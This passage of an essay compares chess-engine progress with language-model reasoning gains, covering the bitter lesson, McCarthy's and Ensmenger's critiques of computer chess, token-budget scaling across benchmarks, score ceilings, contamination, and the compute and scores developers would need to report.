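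Reasoning models fall between Sutton's two categories. When Patel raised reinforcement learning on math problems, Sutton agreed that a model can have a real goal there, which is to find the proof, but said that learning about the physical world is different. Training on problems with checkable answers resembles AlphaZero's self-play because the model learns from its own attempts. But a reasoning model has already been trained on human writing when this stage begins, while AlphaZero began with random moves.

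Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and the "soft" one is that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is meant. Language models contain human knowledge, but it comes mostly from the people who wrote the training text, not from the researchers who built the model.

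### Racing fruit flies

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought researchers had wasted the opportunity. A month after Deep Blue's victory, he compared computer chess in *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997) to what genetics would have become if geneticists had concentrated since 1910 on breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

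McCarthy complained that programmers had dropped ideas about thinking because brute force won more games. People look at only a few promising moves, remember why a similar move failed, and divide a position into parts that they can study separately. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8 by 32 board. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs that always treat the board as a whole could not search deeply.

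In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, an earlier draft, McCarthy (1989) also blamed the incentives. Tournaments encouraged people to plan only one to three years ahead, and both sport and commerce encouraged them to hide their improvements. McCarthy proposed contests in which programs would answer questions about difficult positions, and the one that examined the fewest positions would win. In 1997 he suggested tournaments with one second per move on identical machines.

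McCarthy was right that programs could search thousands or even millions of times more efficiently. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 reached a rating of about 2,800 while examining roughly 340,000 times fewer positions per move than Deep Blue. But this efficiency came from programmers who wanted to win games and tested their ideas in thousands of very fast ones. McCarthy was wrong that a strong Go program would have to divide the board into parts. AlphaGo's programmers didn't build in such a division, though its networks may have learned something like it. His complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss, because stronger play does not by itself explain how people play well while examining so few positions.

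*Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) examines how the choice of chess affected the field. Geneticists' choice of the fruit fly had favored research on heredity over embryos. The choice of chess likewise favored deep search, partly for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Chess already had a notation that was easy to enter into a computer, centuries of recorded games, numerical ratings and regular tournaments. Minimax was easy to program and improved with every new machine. Researchers could therefore show steady progress, which was valuable in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to cuts in AI funding.

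Ensmenger concludes that chess distracted researchers from ideas with wider uses and produced little fundamental theory. We cannot know what they would have discovered otherwise, and chess later served as a test for AlphaZero's general learning method. His account of how a good measure of progress attracts research is more convincing, and it applies to reasoning models too. Developers train them largely on mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which also makes progress easiest to demonstrate in those subjects.

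### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, more computation has often produced fairly steady gains. Doubling the speed of many chess programs added roughly 60 to 80 Elo points, although strong modern programs gain much less. For language models, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites smooth improvements on reasoning tasks when a model makes more attempts or explores more lines of reasoning.

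The rate varies enormously between tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual token budget with a larger one. Dividing the average gain by the number of doublings gives:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
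| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues report little further improvement on TerminalBench, but its budget grew by less than half. The gain per doubling was close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. Gains varied widely between models, so these averages are only a rough guide to what another doubling would add.

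Method and computation also depend on each other in both fields. In the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a commenter points out that Stockfish's neural network needs more memory than a typical computer had in 1997. Hippke adds that Leela gains slightly more than traditional programs from extra computation and does worse when it has little. In language models, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that matter more at larger scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. How much a model gains from longer thinking probably depends on its training in the same way.

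In both fields, people who explain a success may have a financial interest in the explanation. IBM credited Deep Blue's victory to a kind of computer that it sold. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI as a company that bet on scaling and had to change its corporate structure to raise money for more computation. Such a company has a reason to emphasize what computation can do. Sutton has an interest on the other side, because he and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience. He says on the Sequoia Capital podcast that he had discussed investment with the hosts that day. These interests don't make either explanation wrong, but they are a good reason to prefer measurements to announcements.

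### Where it fails or weakens

Anyone with an old chess program can run it on a new machine, as Hyatt and Hippke did. This isn't always possible, because IBM took Deep Blue apart after the match, and one of the programmers of Cray Blitz told a commenter under Christiano's post that he no longer had the 1983 source code. People can also rerun language models with published weights years later. But a closed model runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can change or retire it. The o3 that OpenAI released was not the version that had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI. The UK's AI Security Institute received two successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so a model's name may not identify exactly which version someone tested.

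Scores create another difference. Elo ratings have no fixed upper limit, while a benchmark score stops at 100%. One way to reduce the distortion is to treat the benchmark as an opponent and convert the proportion of tasks solved, p, with the Elo formula:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

If benchmark scores are converted to chess rating points, going from 50% to 51% adds 7 points, while going from 98% to 99% adds 122. With maximum effort, DeepSeek V4 Flash gains 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-2, so longer thinking looks three times as valuable on the harder test. The converted gains are 75 and 108 points, so most of that difference may come from the 100% ceiling on scores. The conversion assumes that tasks behave like chess opponents, and it can't measure further progress on a benchmark that a model has completely solved.

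A flat curve is ambiguous for the same reason. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, the oldest and the newest of five models both stopped improving before they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues think the oldest had reached the limit of its ability, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. Epoch AI says that models approach the maximum score on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show long trends. Chess has a milder version of this problem, since strong programs draw more of their games.

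A language model's training data can also contain the test or closely resemble it. A chess program cannot memorize a whole game in advance, because its opponent chooses half the moves. It can store openings and endgames, but an experimenter can remove them, as Christiano wanted. It is harder to remove what a language model has learned from its training data. Epoch AI notes that developers now write much of their training data for the tasks they want models to do well, and that tuning a model to benchmarks can exaggerate its progress. It guesses that the exaggeration is modest, because some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. The older chess disputes also have no close equivalent to better data, which Epoch AI considers a major source of progress.

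A chain of thought is also a different kind of computation from a chess search. The rules of chess determine exactly which moves are legal and when a program has won, whereas a language model generates its own steps, any of which can be wrong. A developer can add something closer to tree search, in which a second model scores partial solutions, but those scores can be wrong too.

The experiments of McFadyen and colleagues suggest how much a reliable check helps. Repeated attempts added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the researchers told models whether each submitted answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they didn't. On HealthBench, models without feedback sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. The form of the extra computation also matters, since several shorter attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where a model works step by step on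 a computer. "Twice as much computation" is therefore a less precise description for a language model than for a chess program on a faster machine.

Finally, all the work on Deep Blue's chips was for chess, so it makes sense to compare that work with the machine's rating. A language model's training serves thousands of uses, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of it to count toward a score in mathematics. There is also no single gain to divide, because the value of doubling the token budget varies by a factor of about 100 among the benchmarks in the table.

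### Did researchers choose an unusually smooth case?

A commenter under Christiano's post argued that chess was weak evidence about AI as a whole. Progress is slow, by definition, on a problem that takes decades to solve. Christiano had also chosen chess for its long, consistent record, and that criterion tends to exclude fields where one discovery changed everything. The commenter thought chess programs had improved through faster machines and many small tricks that worked only in chess. In other fields, one paper might reduce the necessary computation by 20 orders of magnitude, or almost all the progress might come from hardware.

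Christiano agreed that board games had an unusually early start, because researchers had an obvious, simple method to try. But he knew of very few enormous leaps on problems that people already cared about, and he thought machine learning also advanced by slowly accumulating small tricks. Chess was useful mainly because its measure of performance had stayed the same, while researchers in image recognition kept moving to harder tests. He wanted similar studies of other problems, such as factoring large numbers, and expected someone who knew the history of several fields to make better forecasts than someone who dismissed them all as special cases.

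That is a good reason to study chess, but not to apply its percentages to other fields. Nielsen mentions factoring as a field where algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes account for most of the algorithmic gain they found in language models, which is evidence against the view that progress comes from many small tricks. Computer Go also had large jumps, in 2006 and 2015. Chess remains the best-documented case, but its smooth record gives little reason to expect one in other fields.

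### What developers would have to report

Four scores would be enough to divide the gain on one benchmark between reasoning training and longer thinking:

| | Short token budget | Long token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | a | b |
| Same model after reasoning training | c | d |

The total gain is d − a. Training's share is (c − a)/(d − a) if it is counted first and (d − b)/(d − a) if it is counted second. The interaction is d − b − c + a. Epoch AI and Ord had only an older model in place of the base model and no value for b. With all four scores, people would know how large the interaction was, though they could still disagree about how to divide it.

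Comparing models at only two token budgets can mislead if one model's scores level off between them, so developers should publish scores across a wide range of budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this, along with comparing generations of models at matching budgets and stating how many answers a model may submit and what feedback it gets. Scores at high budgets show what someone with a lot of money could do with a model, and scores at low budgets show what almost anyone could do with it. The limits also need a common unit, because published tests variously limit output tokens, turns or elapsed time, and McFadyen and colleagues had to convert them.

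Developers should also report the training compute, separately for the base model and for reinforcement learning. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score came from a better training method or from more training. They also need to report cost per task, because a token from a large model can cost many times more than one from a small model, and because a model that thinks longer sometimes finishes in fewer steps.

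Some of this information is already public. The AI Security Institute has published scores at different token budgets for 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every model took every test. ARC Prize lists scores and costs per task, often at several levels of effort. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions, but only for open models. DeepSeek disclosed the chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. None has published all of this information for a leading closed model.

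The largest gap in the public data is on compute used after pre-training, including for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says there is too little data to estimate even how fast this compute is growing. Its best guess is that better software cuts the total training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.
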